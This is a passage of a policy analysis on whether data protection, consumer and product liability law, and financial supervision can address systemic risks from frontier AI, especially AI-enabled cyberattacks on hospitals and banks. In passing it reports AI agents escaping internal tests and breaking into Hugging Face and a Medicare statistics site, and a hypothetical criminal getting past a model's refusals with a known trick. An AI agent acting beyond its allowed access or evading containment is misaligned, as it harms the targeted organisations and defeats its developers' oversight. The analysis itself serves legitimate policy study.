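Privacy regulators can act quickly. Brazil's ANPD stopped Meta's training six days after the new policy took effect, and DeepSeek halted new downloads eight days after South Korea's PIPC announced its investigation. Neither regulator first had to prove that anyone had suffered serious harm.

Data protection regulators can also act against foreign companies. Canada's commissioner relied on X and xAI having a "real and substantial connection" to the country, which did not require an office there. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, both companies earned money from their services, and personal information crossed the border.

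The suspensions of DeepSeek's downloads and Meta's training ended within months, after the companies made promises about notices, objections and data transfers. There was no suspension in Canada, which could not order one.

The ICO has also obtained changes without formal orders. In October 2026 it announced that ten leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes after two years of supervision. They would give people clearer information and better ways to use their rights, and would assess their own safeguards more rigorously. These changes improve privacy, but none would stop a model from attacking a computer network.

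### A lawfully trained model that finds software flaws

An American company could train a model on source code and security manuals. It could have a lawful basis for using the personal data in them, such as programmers' names and email addresses, and respect people's objections. The finished model could still find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them.

A privacy regulator that examined the training would have nothing to correct. Even if it found a few email addresses that should not have been in the data and ordered the company to remove them, the model would find software flaws just as well. The danger comes from this model's skill with software, which has almost nothing to do with the personal data it learned from. In the Grok case, personal data was part of the harm, because Grok turned photographs of people into sexualised images of them.

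The legitimate interests test does not solve this problem because it weighs the developer's interests against those of the people in the data, in this case the programmers. It leaves out the patients of a hospital that the model might later help someone attack. An order to destroy the model, like the one against Alipay, would also be hard to justify because the developer trained the model lawfully.

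Before release, the company tests the model in California by giving it hacking tools and letting hundreds of agents attack practice networks. These networks contain no real people's data. The dangerous capability exists, but nobody has used it against a real network, so there is no breach to report.

A foreign regulator would also struggle to show that its law applied. An unreleased model has no Canadian users or revenue, which were central to the commissioner's jurisdiction over xAI. The UK GDPR covers a company without a British establishment mainly when it offers goods or services to people in the country or monitors their behaviour, and a private test in California does neither. If the agents escaped and copied British medical records, the ICO would have a stronger case, but the company could still dispute whether the law applied to it. If they took mainly aggregate statistics and source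 code, as in Australia's Medicare breach, the ICO might have nothing to investigate.

Suppose a company sells an AI model and a criminal uses it to shut down a water utility's pumps. The attack does not process anyone's personal data, so data protection law gives the people who lose their water no claim.

The result is different if the criminal uses the model to lock a hospital's patient records. Loss of access to personal data counts as a breach under the UK GDPR, so the hospital would have to notify the ICO and could face a fine if its security had been poor. The duties of the model's developer would be much less certain, because it is not normally the controller of the hospital's records.

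If a company publishes a model's weights, an order against its own service will not affect the downloaded copies. Anyone who runs a copy and processes personal data with it may become a controller with duties of their own. A bank would probably comply with those duties, but a criminal group would not, and regulators could not enforce a deletion order against people they cannot find.

A regulator would also need people who could test the model. The ICO chose developers for its supervision programme based on how likely they were to break the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists legitimate interests, sensitive data, transparency, access to data and the right to object as the five subjects the ICO examined, so the programme did not cover a model's ability to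 attack networks.

The Grok case shows how much a privacy regulator may depend on a company's own account. Canada's commissioner worked from the companies' written statements and public sources. X said its new measures had cut violations involving unwanted sexual content by about half, but the commissioner could not tell how many there had been before. Measuring how well a model can attack computer networks is considerably harder than counting sexualised images. Brazil's ANPD would have the same problem if the AI bill made it responsible for frontier models.

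### How far the law could stretch

Data protection law is written in general terms, so regulators could interpret it to cover more of these cases. According to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), the ICO has already said that existing UK GDPR duties, including security, apply to AI agents. In October the ICO confirmed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent agent tests and deployments, after reports of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

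The ICO wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards were in place. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". On this view, a company that gives agents hacking tools without properly containing them could be responsible for any personal data they take, even if no employee told them to. That reading seems fair, and a large fine would give developers a reason to contain their agents. But the law would apply only if the breach involved personal data, so the company's liability would depend on which files the agents happened to open.

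Security duties could do more to protect the organisations that models might attack. The UK GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the "state of the art". If a model can find and exploit a flaw within hours, a hospital that waits a month to install a fix may no longer meet that standard. Requiring faster fixes would protect patients against any model, including one with published weights or one whose developer ignores British law. This may be the most useful thing data protection law can do about systemic risk, though it would not cover a pump controller that holds no personal data.

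#### Impact assessments

Impact assessments could also cover more than they usually do. The UK GDPR requires them to consider risks to "natural persons", a term that is not limited to the people whose data a company processes. Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, reads Canada's Grok findings as a warning that developers may be accountable when their systems enable harmful or foreseeable misuse of personal information. If a model can break into networks, its use to steal patient records is foreseeable.

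Whether this argument applies depends on where the model runs. If a criminal uses an agent on the developer's own servers and the stolen records pass through them, the case resembles Grok, because the developer hosts the tool that processes the data. If the model only writes an attack program and the criminal runs it elsewhere, the developer may never handle the records. If the weights are published, the criminal can run both the model and the attack on his own machines. The Canadian findings are also a weak precedent for hacking, since the companies rejected them and the commissioner could not enforce them without going to court.

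Even a broad assessment depends on the developer's judgement. Under the UK GDPR, a developer must consult the ICO before processing data only if it concludes that a high risk remains after its safeguards. If it rates the risk as low, as xAI did with sexualised deepfakes, the ICO may not learn of the risk until something goes wrong.

#### Wider powers

Parliaments could let privacy regulators impose larger fines, inspect companies and issue binding orders. With such powers, Canada's privacy commissioner could have issued a binding order against Grok. But stronger powers would make little difference for the model that finds software flaws if the regulator could use them only when personal data was involved.

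A legislature could remove that condition and let the privacy regulator act on dangerous capabilities. That would amount to a frontier AI law enforced by a privacy regulator, which would need engineers to test models and perhaps access to classified information about threats. A body such as the AI Security Institute already has much of that expertise, so it would probably be easier to give that body legal powers or require it to work with the privacy regulator.

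Privacy regulators also have much work left within their existing remit. The ICO found that many developers do not know well enough whether their training data contains personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. The ICO also accepts that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and has raised this with the government.

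The ICO was collecting evidence on agents until November 20, 2026, for new guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Its enquiries into the agent tests are likely to show sooner how much it thinks existing law covers. The enquiries were still under way in October, and no outcome has been confirmed since.

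## Consumer and product law: buyers, defects and harm to outsiders

Consumer and product liability law can apply to an AI system that processes no personal data, so it covers some harm that privacy regulators cannot address. Its main purpose is to compensate people after a business has misled them, sold them something inadequate or injured them with an unsafe product. But it developed around buyers and their purchases, and people who lose access to a public service because of an AI-assisted attack may have bought nothing from the developer.

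### Three tools

The Australian Consumer Law contains the three usual tools:

| | Ban on misleading conduct | Consumer guarantees | Liability for defective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone who suffers loss because of the conduct, and the regulator | Mainly the buyer, including a business for many purchases under A$100,000 | An injured person, even one who bought nothing, and some people who suffer loss because of that injury |
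| What they must prove | That a business misled people, though not that it meant to or was careless | That the goods or service fell below a guaranteed standard, such as fitness for purpose | That the goods were less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury |
| Main remedies | Compensation, court orders and, for false claims, penalties | Repair, replacement, refund or compensation | Compensation from the manufacturer |

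The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a small business that pays A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them even if it acted honestly. It may recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier because the chatbot was not fit for its purpose. The cost can therefore reach a company that can fix the fault, as long as each company in the chain bought from the next.

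The ban on misleading conduct could also make developers' public safety promises enforceable. If a company advertised that it tested every model for cyberattack skills before release but did not, the regulator could take it to court before anyone was hurt. An Australian court has penalised the travel site Trivago because its algorithm produced results that misled consumers. But the ban does not require developers to make such promises or to test their models.

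### The Australian review

In its review, published in October 2025, the Treasury concluded that the consumer law was "generally well adapted" to AI and that the regulator needed no new powers. It also found too little evidence to justify copying an EU proposal under which courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's failure.

The review did find a problem with the word "goods". Manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods, and although the law lists computer software as goods, a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers may be a service. In a 2016 case about the games company Valve, the court held that downloaded software was goods but that data a computer cannot execute might not be goods. A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a developer could argue that publishing them supplies data, not software. The Treasury suggested naming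 digital products in the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer".

It also suggested changing the defence that protects a manufacturer from liability if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. AI companies keep updating their products after supply. If a faulty update disabled the same product in dozens of clinics, the developer could say that the product had been safe when supplied. The Treasury would consider basing the defence on whether the defect existed when the manufacturer gave up control of the goods, which would close this gap for products that count as goods.

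The minister can already set mandatory safety standards for consumer goods before any harm occurs, including the tests they must pass. The Treasury found no evidence that AI needed such a standard yet, and most of those it consulted did not want one. The power covers only household goods and a few related services, such as installation and repair. It would probably not apply to a model that customers use over the internet, and it could not apply to one that a developer uses only internally.

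The review's conclusions are reasonable for its scope, which was how well the law protects consumers. It mentions that AI could find unknown flaws in common business software, but none of its six findings deals with that risk. It was also published eight months before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics site. The Australian Treasury has said the government will keep the law under review as AI agents develop.

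### Whether software is a product

Japan's Product Liability Act makes a manufacturer pay for injury or property damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. But a "product" must be a movable object. The economy ministry's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) explains that AI software alone does not qualify, although a robot containing it does. A patient injured by a hospital robot's faulty AI therefore does not have to prove negligence, while a patient injured by the same fault in an online service does.

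To prove negligence in Japan, the patient has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. METI thinks courts should give a company some credit for following the government's voluntary AI guidelines, though this would not settle the case. The guidelines could therefore influence who pays after an accident, even though nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

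Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). In the same guide, Yamada, Komori and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether Japan will follow the EU.

Britain has a similar gap but is closer to filling it. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but only for death, injury and damage to private property, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. The Act generally applies to AI only when it is built into a physical product. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, called the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in the terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025).

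On October 8, 2026, it opened a consultation on its provisional proposals, which the Law Commission's *Product liability* page summarises. The most relevant would:

- treat software and AI systems as products, including those that people download;
- make more companies potentially liable, such as online marketplaces and a foreign producer's authorised representative in the UK;
- let a court presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the company shows otherwise;
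- compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data.

The presumption would help a claimant who has no access to a model's training records or test results. But a claim would still require a defect, and the present defences would remain in updated form. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, after which Parliament would have to act on it.

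### Brazil's consumer code and the AI consumer bill

Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 protects outsiders better. It imposes strict liability and duties to inform consumers, and both can extend to AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*. Article 17 protects every victim of a defective product or service as a consumer, so a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the manufacturer. Because the code covers services as well as products, it avoids most of the difficulty that Australia, Japan and Britain have with software.

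A Brazilian judge can shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim's account is plausible or the victim is at a disadvantage. Public prosecutors and consumer associations can sue on behalf of many people. The company is not liable if it proves that there was no defect, or that the victim or a third party was solely to blame.

A committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved an AI consumer bill on June 23, 2026, but the bill would add little to the regulation of systemic risk. Its rapporteur, David Soares, combined three earlier bills into it. TeleSíntese reports that companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and explain in plain language what its algorithms are for. People could ask for the criteria used in an automated decision, such as a refusal of credit, and have a person review the decision. They could also have their data deleted from AI training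 sets, except for some credit information.

None of these provisions concerns cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. They come closest to addressing large-scale harm with a ban on discriminatory AI systems and audits to detect discrimination, since one biased model could affect millions of loan applicants.

### A hospital shut down by an attack

In a hypothetical case, a criminal subscribes to an American company's general-purpose model and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it. The attack closes the hospital for a week. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The police never identify the criminal.

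The developer's only customer in this story is the criminal, so consumer guarantees give the hospital no claim against it. In Australia the hospital might have a claim against whoever sold it the flawed software, but the guarantees would probably not cover a hospital-wide system that cost more than A$100,000. The patient's family has better options:

| | Can the family sue without having bought anything? | Does strict liability cover the model? |
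|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Uncertain, because an online model may be a service |
| Brazil | Yes, as victims of a defective service | Yes, if the service was defective |
| Japan | Yes, for negligence | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for negligence | No, but the Law Commission's proposals could change this |

#### Was the model defective?

A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can cut a person. The developer would make the same argument about a model that helps programmers find flaws, since a hospital's own engineers need that ability to repair its software. The family would have a stronger argument if the model was supposed to refuse such requests and the criminal got past its safeguards with a well-known trick. A court could then ask how much resistance to such tricks people are entitled to expect.

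In Australia the developer could also argue that nobody had the technical knowledge to discover the defect when it supplied the model. This defence would be weak if the defect involved a trick that researchers had already published, but stronger if the trick was new.

#### Did the developer cause the harm?

In most of these countries, the greatest obstacle to holding a developer liable for criminal misuse of its AI is that the criminal chose to commit the crime. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered such cases in a July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing.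 There are exceptions if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable.

This approach protects developers of frontier models more than companies with narrower products. The developer of a tool sold only for breaking into networks could be liable, while the developer of a general model that does the job better might not be. The comparison with a knife is also imperfect, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor its customers and close their accounts, while a knife manufacturer cannot see what its customers are doing. The hospital's case would be much stronger if the developer's staff had flagged this criminal and done nothing. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over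 the Tumbler Ridge shooting may show how a Canadian court treats a similar warning.

Japanese law starts from a similar principle. METI explains that another person's decision usually breaks the link between a system and the harm. It cites a case in which a driver scratched his car on a narrow road while following his navigation system. The court held that he should have judged the road himself.

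But Japanese courts have also held companies liable for carelessly helping someone else do wrong, including one that leased karaoke machines without checking that the customer had arranged a copyright licence. The hospital could argue that the developer likewise supplied the means without checking. That argument is harder to make here because unlicensed karaoke was a likely result of the lease, while very few of a chatbot's users attack hospitals.

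In Brazil the developer would argue that the criminal was solely to blame. The family could reply that the safeguards had failed, and might point out that Brazilian courts make banks pay for third parties' fraud in banking operations, because fraud is part of the risk of running a bank. The comparison helps the family but is far from decisive, because victims of bank fraud are usually harmed through the bank's own accounts and payments.

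American courts may also disagree with one another. An analysis quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) predicts that states will differ on developers' liability for misuse, as they already do on liability for the misuse of guns.

#### If an agent had attacked on its own

If nobody directed the attack, however, the UKJT considers it "highly likely", according to Freshfields, that the developer or the company using the AI would be liable for harm from the AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The UKJT published this view on July 7, 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack made such acts much easier to foresee.

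The UKJT's statement is not law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. English law may therefore deal with loss of control better than with deliberate misuse, at least for compensation. The victims would still need to prove negligence, because strict product liability applies only once a company has supplied a product, and OpenAI had not supplied its research model to anyone.

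#### Who could pay?

A leading developer could pay the hospital's $20 million, but a small company that had fine-tuned a published model to remove its refusals might not be able to. An anonymous programmer who had done the same would be as hard to find as the criminal.

Australian law treats the importer as the manufacturer if the actual manufacturer has no place of business in the country. This works for physical goods, but if an Australian uses a foreign developer's model on a server in Texas, there may be no importer to sue.

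The family might then sue the hospital, which is nearby and has insurance. Mills & Reeve explain that the UKJT's statement gives the example of a hospital trust that cannot escape liability for a faulty AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it may seek a contribution from them. In this attack the hospital was not using the model, so the family would probably have to show that the hospital's security was inadequate. If they succeeded, the hospital would have to compensate them even though it was also a victim of the attack.

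### Whether liability makes developers careful

Economists defend liability as a way to prevent harm as well as to compensate for it. A company that must pay for accidents has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The government doesn't need to know which precautions are best, because the developer, which knows its model better, will look for them. *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a submission to the Treasury's review of the same name, similarly argued that the law should give those best able to reduce the risk an incentive to do so.

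Imagine a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $4 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It avoids an average of $20 million in harm a year (0.5% of $4 billion), so it is worth buying. A developer that expected to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. The calculation changes if the developer expects to pay less:

| Situation | Average yearly saving for the developer | Does it buy the $10 million safeguard? |
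|---|---|---|
| It would pay for all the harm | $20 million | Yes |
| It has only $500 million in assets | $2.5 million | No |
| Victims claim only a tenth of their losses | $2 million | No |
| Victims can trace only one disaster in four to its model | $5 million | No |

These problems can occur together. If the developer had $500 million and victims could trace one disaster in four, the safeguard would save it only about $625,000 a year. Systemic harm makes each problem more likely. The damage can exceed any company's assets, and it can cost millions of people a few hundred dollars each, too little to justify a lawsuit. An attacker can also use several models, or run a published one on their own computer and leave no record with its developer.

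Collective lawsuits let consumers combine small claims. Brazil already allows them, and the Law Commission has begun to review whether England and Wales should have a new regime for consumer collective actions. Any change there is years away, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England and Wales announces a review*.

Liability is still somewhat useful for regulating the largest developers, because they have a great deal to lose and a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal messages and test results that a regulator without inspection powers would not see. But this disclosure usually comes years after the event, and liability is a poor substitute for testing when the harm is irreversible.

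### What insurance and strict liability would change

Compulsory insurance would help with the problem of limited assets. If the developer with $500 million had to insure against the whole $4 billion, and its premium matched the risk, the safeguard would cut that premium by about $20 million a year. This would give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard. The insurer could also act much like a private inspector by demanding tests or refusing cover.

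Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and frontier models have very few. A single model could also help attackers hit hundreds of hospitals in the same week, so the claims would arrive together. Insurers would probably limit cover or exclude such events. Legal uncertainty also makes insurance harder to get. A discussion paper by the Law Commission (2025) warns that without insurance, victims may receive nothing or need help at public expense.

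Many countries deal with this problem for nuclear power by making the plant's operator liable without fault, requiring insurance up to a fixed amount and having the state cover some of the losses above it. A similar scheme for AI would ensure that victims received some compensation, but it would leave taxpayers with the largest losses and so give developers less reason to prevent the disasters that cause them.

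Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But under the usual form, it would still have to show a defect and a causal link to the attack. The law might also not cover the hospital's lost income, since product liability laws mainly protect people and private property.

A law could go further and make developers pay for the harm caused by certain crimes committed with their models, even if the models had no defect. The hospital would then have a good claim if it could identify the model. But developers would also pay for attacks that the criminal could have carried out with other tools, and they might stop offering security features that hospitals need. Developers who publish model weights might also be unable to get insurance for doing so.

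A legislature could limit these costs by applying the rule only to the most capable models, and only to serious attacks that the model made substantially easier. None of the reforms proposed in Australia, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom includes such a rule. Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence comes closest, but it would punish the developer and not by itself compensate the hospital.

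## Financial supervisors: frontier models as a threat to financial stability

Central banks and financial regulators worried about systemic risk long before anyone applied the term to AI. In finance it means the risk that trouble at one institution spreads to others until the system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as payments and loans. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it could not repay the firms that had lent to it. Lenders then stopped trusting other banks that might have similar losses, including some that turned out to be sound.

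Laws on AI mostly deal with what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, whereas financial supervisors look at how institutions are linked. Even a mediocre model could threaten the financial system if every bank relied on it, but a frontier model that helped someone make a chemical weapon might not affect the banks.

### Three ways for trouble to spread

If many firms come to rely on the same model, one faulty update could, for example, make most British banks block legitimate payments on the same morning. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* adds a less obvious form of this risk, in which banks depend on a handful of AI developers for their cyber defences because frontier models have become the best tools for finding security flaws.

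Similar models may also make similar trades. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for systemic risks, considered what could happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. If they all sell the same bonds, the price falls, which may lead them to sell more. So far this is mostly a prediction. The July report found that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. To learn more, the Bank is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage the portfolios.

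The third danger is that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. The FPC considers this the most immediate of the three.

#### An attack on shared payment software

Suppose eight mid-sized banks send payments with the same company's software.

1. **The break-in.** Criminals use a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in the software and get into one bank.
2. **The shutdown.** The supplier cannot tell whether the other seven banks are affected, so it switches the service off for all eight.
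3. **The missing cash.** A ninth bank uses different software and has no technical problem. It holds £500 million in cash, expects £900 million from the eight banks that day and has to pay out £1.2 billion. Without the £900 million, it is £700 million short.
4. **The reaction.** The ninth bank can borrow, sell government bonds or delay its own payments. A delay passes the shortage on to other banks, and a hurried sale lowers the price of bonds that they also hold.
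5. **The loss of confidence.** Customers hear that payments are failing and move their money out of banks that nobody attacked.

The ninth bank was solvent and well defended, but its links to the other banks still got it into trouble. Supervisors can address most of these steps. They can make banks keep a backup way to pay, and the central bank can lend the ninth bank £700 million against its bonds. Supervisors can do much less about the first step, which a capable model could let the criminals repeat at several suppliers in one week.

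### The Bank of England's analysis

Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, changed the Bank's view of the danger. Oakes, a member of the FPC, called such developments "a step change in cyber capability" in a speech to bankers.

The FPC relied largely on tests by the AI Security Institute. In one, GPT-5.5 worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The newest models also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. But nobody was defending those networks, so the FPC accepts that the results do not show that a model could reliably break into a major bank.

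Its argument about repairs does not depend on that. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but had reported only 1,596, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Each fix changes working software and may break something else. If one fix in 200 caused an outage, a bank that made 40 fixes a month would have an outage about every five months. At 20 times that rate, it would have four a month, even without a successful attack.

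The FPC set out three scenarios in July:

| Scenario | Attackers and defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant repairs, and dependence on a few AI developers |
| Middle case | Large banks adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers fall behind | One supplier's failure disrupts many banks at once |
| Worst case | Models improve quickly, criminals get them early and banks adapt too slowly | Attacks on several banks or suppliers disrupt payments and trading |

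Small software companies that serve many large banks deserve the most attention from supervisors. Large banks have the money and staff to adapt, but a small company that serves forty of them may have neither, and the banks may not know how weak it is.

#### The November warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of November 26 says that frontier AI has continued to improve, particularly AI agents and open-weight models, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that these developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and making institutions more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

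The emphasis on open weights follows from an estimate in the July report that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview should appear between August and December 2026.

The same report also warns about borrowing to fund AI, and some headlines conflated the two warnings. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 to build data centres. If investors decided that AI would earn less than they had hoped, lenders and shareholders could lose heavily even if no model had done anything dangerous, and rules on frontier models would not prevent those losses.

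#### Stress tests

The Bank of England already runs both capital and cyber stress tests. The capital tests check whether a bank could survive the losses of a deep recession, and the cyber tests look at how quickly banks could restore a service such as payments and what they would do in the meantime. The Bank's CBEST programme also has friendly hackers imitate real attacks on a bank's systems. Governor Andrew Bailey wrote in July that the Bank requires banks to prove themselves through stress tests and penetration testing, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*.

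Frontier AI is a newer part of this work. The July report says the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, and expects to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, mentions CBEST among the tests that may change. No stress test built around a frontier model has a confirmed result yet.

A useful test would have to include the suppliers. If each bank assumed that the payment company's engineers would help it first, every bank could pass the test, but most would have to wait for help in a real incident.

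### The critical third parties regime

Britain's critical third parties regime gives financial regulators direct power over some of those suppliers. Parliament created it in 2023, and it works in four steps:

1. **Recommendation.** The regulators look for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. They are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Treasury generally acts on their recommendations, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).
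2. **Designation.** The Treasury consults the supplier and the regulators, then names the supplier in regulations.
3. **Duties.** The supplier must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the general principles for banks, as Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains. It must also test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).
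4. **Oversight.** The regulators can demand information and make and enforce rules for these suppliers. In a serious case they can restrict a supplier's services to financial firms.

The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers, including designated ones.

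#### Whether it could reach a model developer

The law does not limit designation to cloud companies. BlackRock, for example, supplies institutions with investment management software. If enough banks came to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, the Treasury could probably designate the service that company provides to them. A committee of MPs has said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

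None of the nine companies was designated because it develops frontier models. Google develops them, but the designated company is its cloud subsidiary, and HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector.

Designating a developer would also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose many British banks use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, and that the regulators treat this as a critical service:

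| Event | Only the cloud company is designated | The developer is designated too |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre fails and the model goes offline | Covered | Covered |
| The developer's faulty update makes the model give wrong answers | Partly covered, because the cloud company must manage risks from its own suppliers | Probably covered |
| A criminal uses the model to attack a bank | Not covered | Probably not covered |
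| The developer's agents escape from an internal test and attack a bank | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The regime protects banks against the failure of services they buy. In the last two rows of the table, the bank is a target and may never have bought anything from the developer. OpenAI's research model, which attacked Hugging Face, had no outside customers, so no regulator could have classed it as a critical service.

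Designation would still have some value because it would require a developer to report major incidents affecting its service to the regulators and speak openly with them. Those conversations might reveal problems beyond the service itself. The developer would also have to plan for outages, which matters more as banks use its model for more of their work.

### What supervisors required of banks after Mythos

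In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier models. They asked boards to understand the risk and firms to fix flaws faster, monitor their suppliers and open-source software, limit access to their systems and prepare to recover from an attack. A group of firms and authorities met the same month and issued guidance in June.

None of this created a new rule, but the FPC's statement can make an existing one stricter in practice. British banks already have a binding duty to keep important services within a set limit of disruption, even in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FPC says that frontier AI may raise the standard for what counts as severe but plausible, and a bank that ignored this would struggle to defend its choice of scenarios.

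It is unconfirmed whether supervisors in Singapore, Australia or Canada imposed new binding requirements on banks because of Mythos. Their existing requirements would already have applied to a bank that someone attacked with its help:

| | Singapore | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) |
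| Legal status | Binding notice | Binding standard | Guidelines, which OSFI applies through its supervision |
| Main demand | No more than four hours of unscheduled downtime for a critical system in any 12 months | Security that matches the threats, with regular testing | Sound management of technology and cyber risk |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | One hour after discovery | 72 hours after learning of it | 24 hours |

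Australia also requires a bank to tell APRA within 10 business days if it discovers a material security weakness that it does not expect to fix promptly. This rule is particularly useful when many new flaws are being found, because APRA can learn of a growing backlog before anyone exploits it, rather than only after an attack, as under a rule on incidents.

Singapore's limit on downtime gives banks a strong reason to build reliable systems, and MAS has punished banks for outages. In November 2023 it stopped DBS, the country's largest bank, from making non-essential IT changes for six months. But a bank worried about exceeding the limit may hesitate to switch off a system when it suspects an attack, or to install an urgent fix that might fail. Supervisors will have to decide how much disruption to accept for the sake of faster repairs.

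Canada's guidelines are less binding in form, but a bank that ignores its supervisor takes a considerable risk. The difference between binding rules and supervisory letters is smaller in banking than in AI policy, because a bank's supervisor can check a month later what the bank has done and use its formal powers if the response is inadequate.

### Bailey's call for international testing

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that cross borders. In a letter on August 31, he told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He urged institutions and technology companies to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. Such letters influence central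 banks, but they are not binding, and the board cannot fine a bank or a developer.

At the end of September Bailey argued that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). After the November report he called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test models before and after their release. He said other countries needed to join Britain in this, whatever they thought of multilateralism (Reuters, *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale*).

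Testing models after release and including China are sensible. The weak point is the order in which he puts testing and regulation, because somebody has to persuade or compel a developer to hand over a model before anyone can test it. The Bank could not have compelled Anthropic to share Claude Mythos 5.1 with the AI Security Institute before release.

His deputy Sarah Breeden has been more open to new rules. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said in June. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), which quotes her, describes the remarks as the Bank's first sign that AI agents need their own rules. The Bank could use such rules to limit what a bank's agents may do with customers' money, but it would need a new law to control what agents do inside a San Francisco AI lab.

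Supervisors have some indirect influence over developers because they can require banks to buy models only under contracts that provide for early notice of changes, access for auditors and a way to switch to another supplier. A developer that wants banks as customers may accept those terms. The terms would not affect a model that no bank uses, or one whose weights are public.

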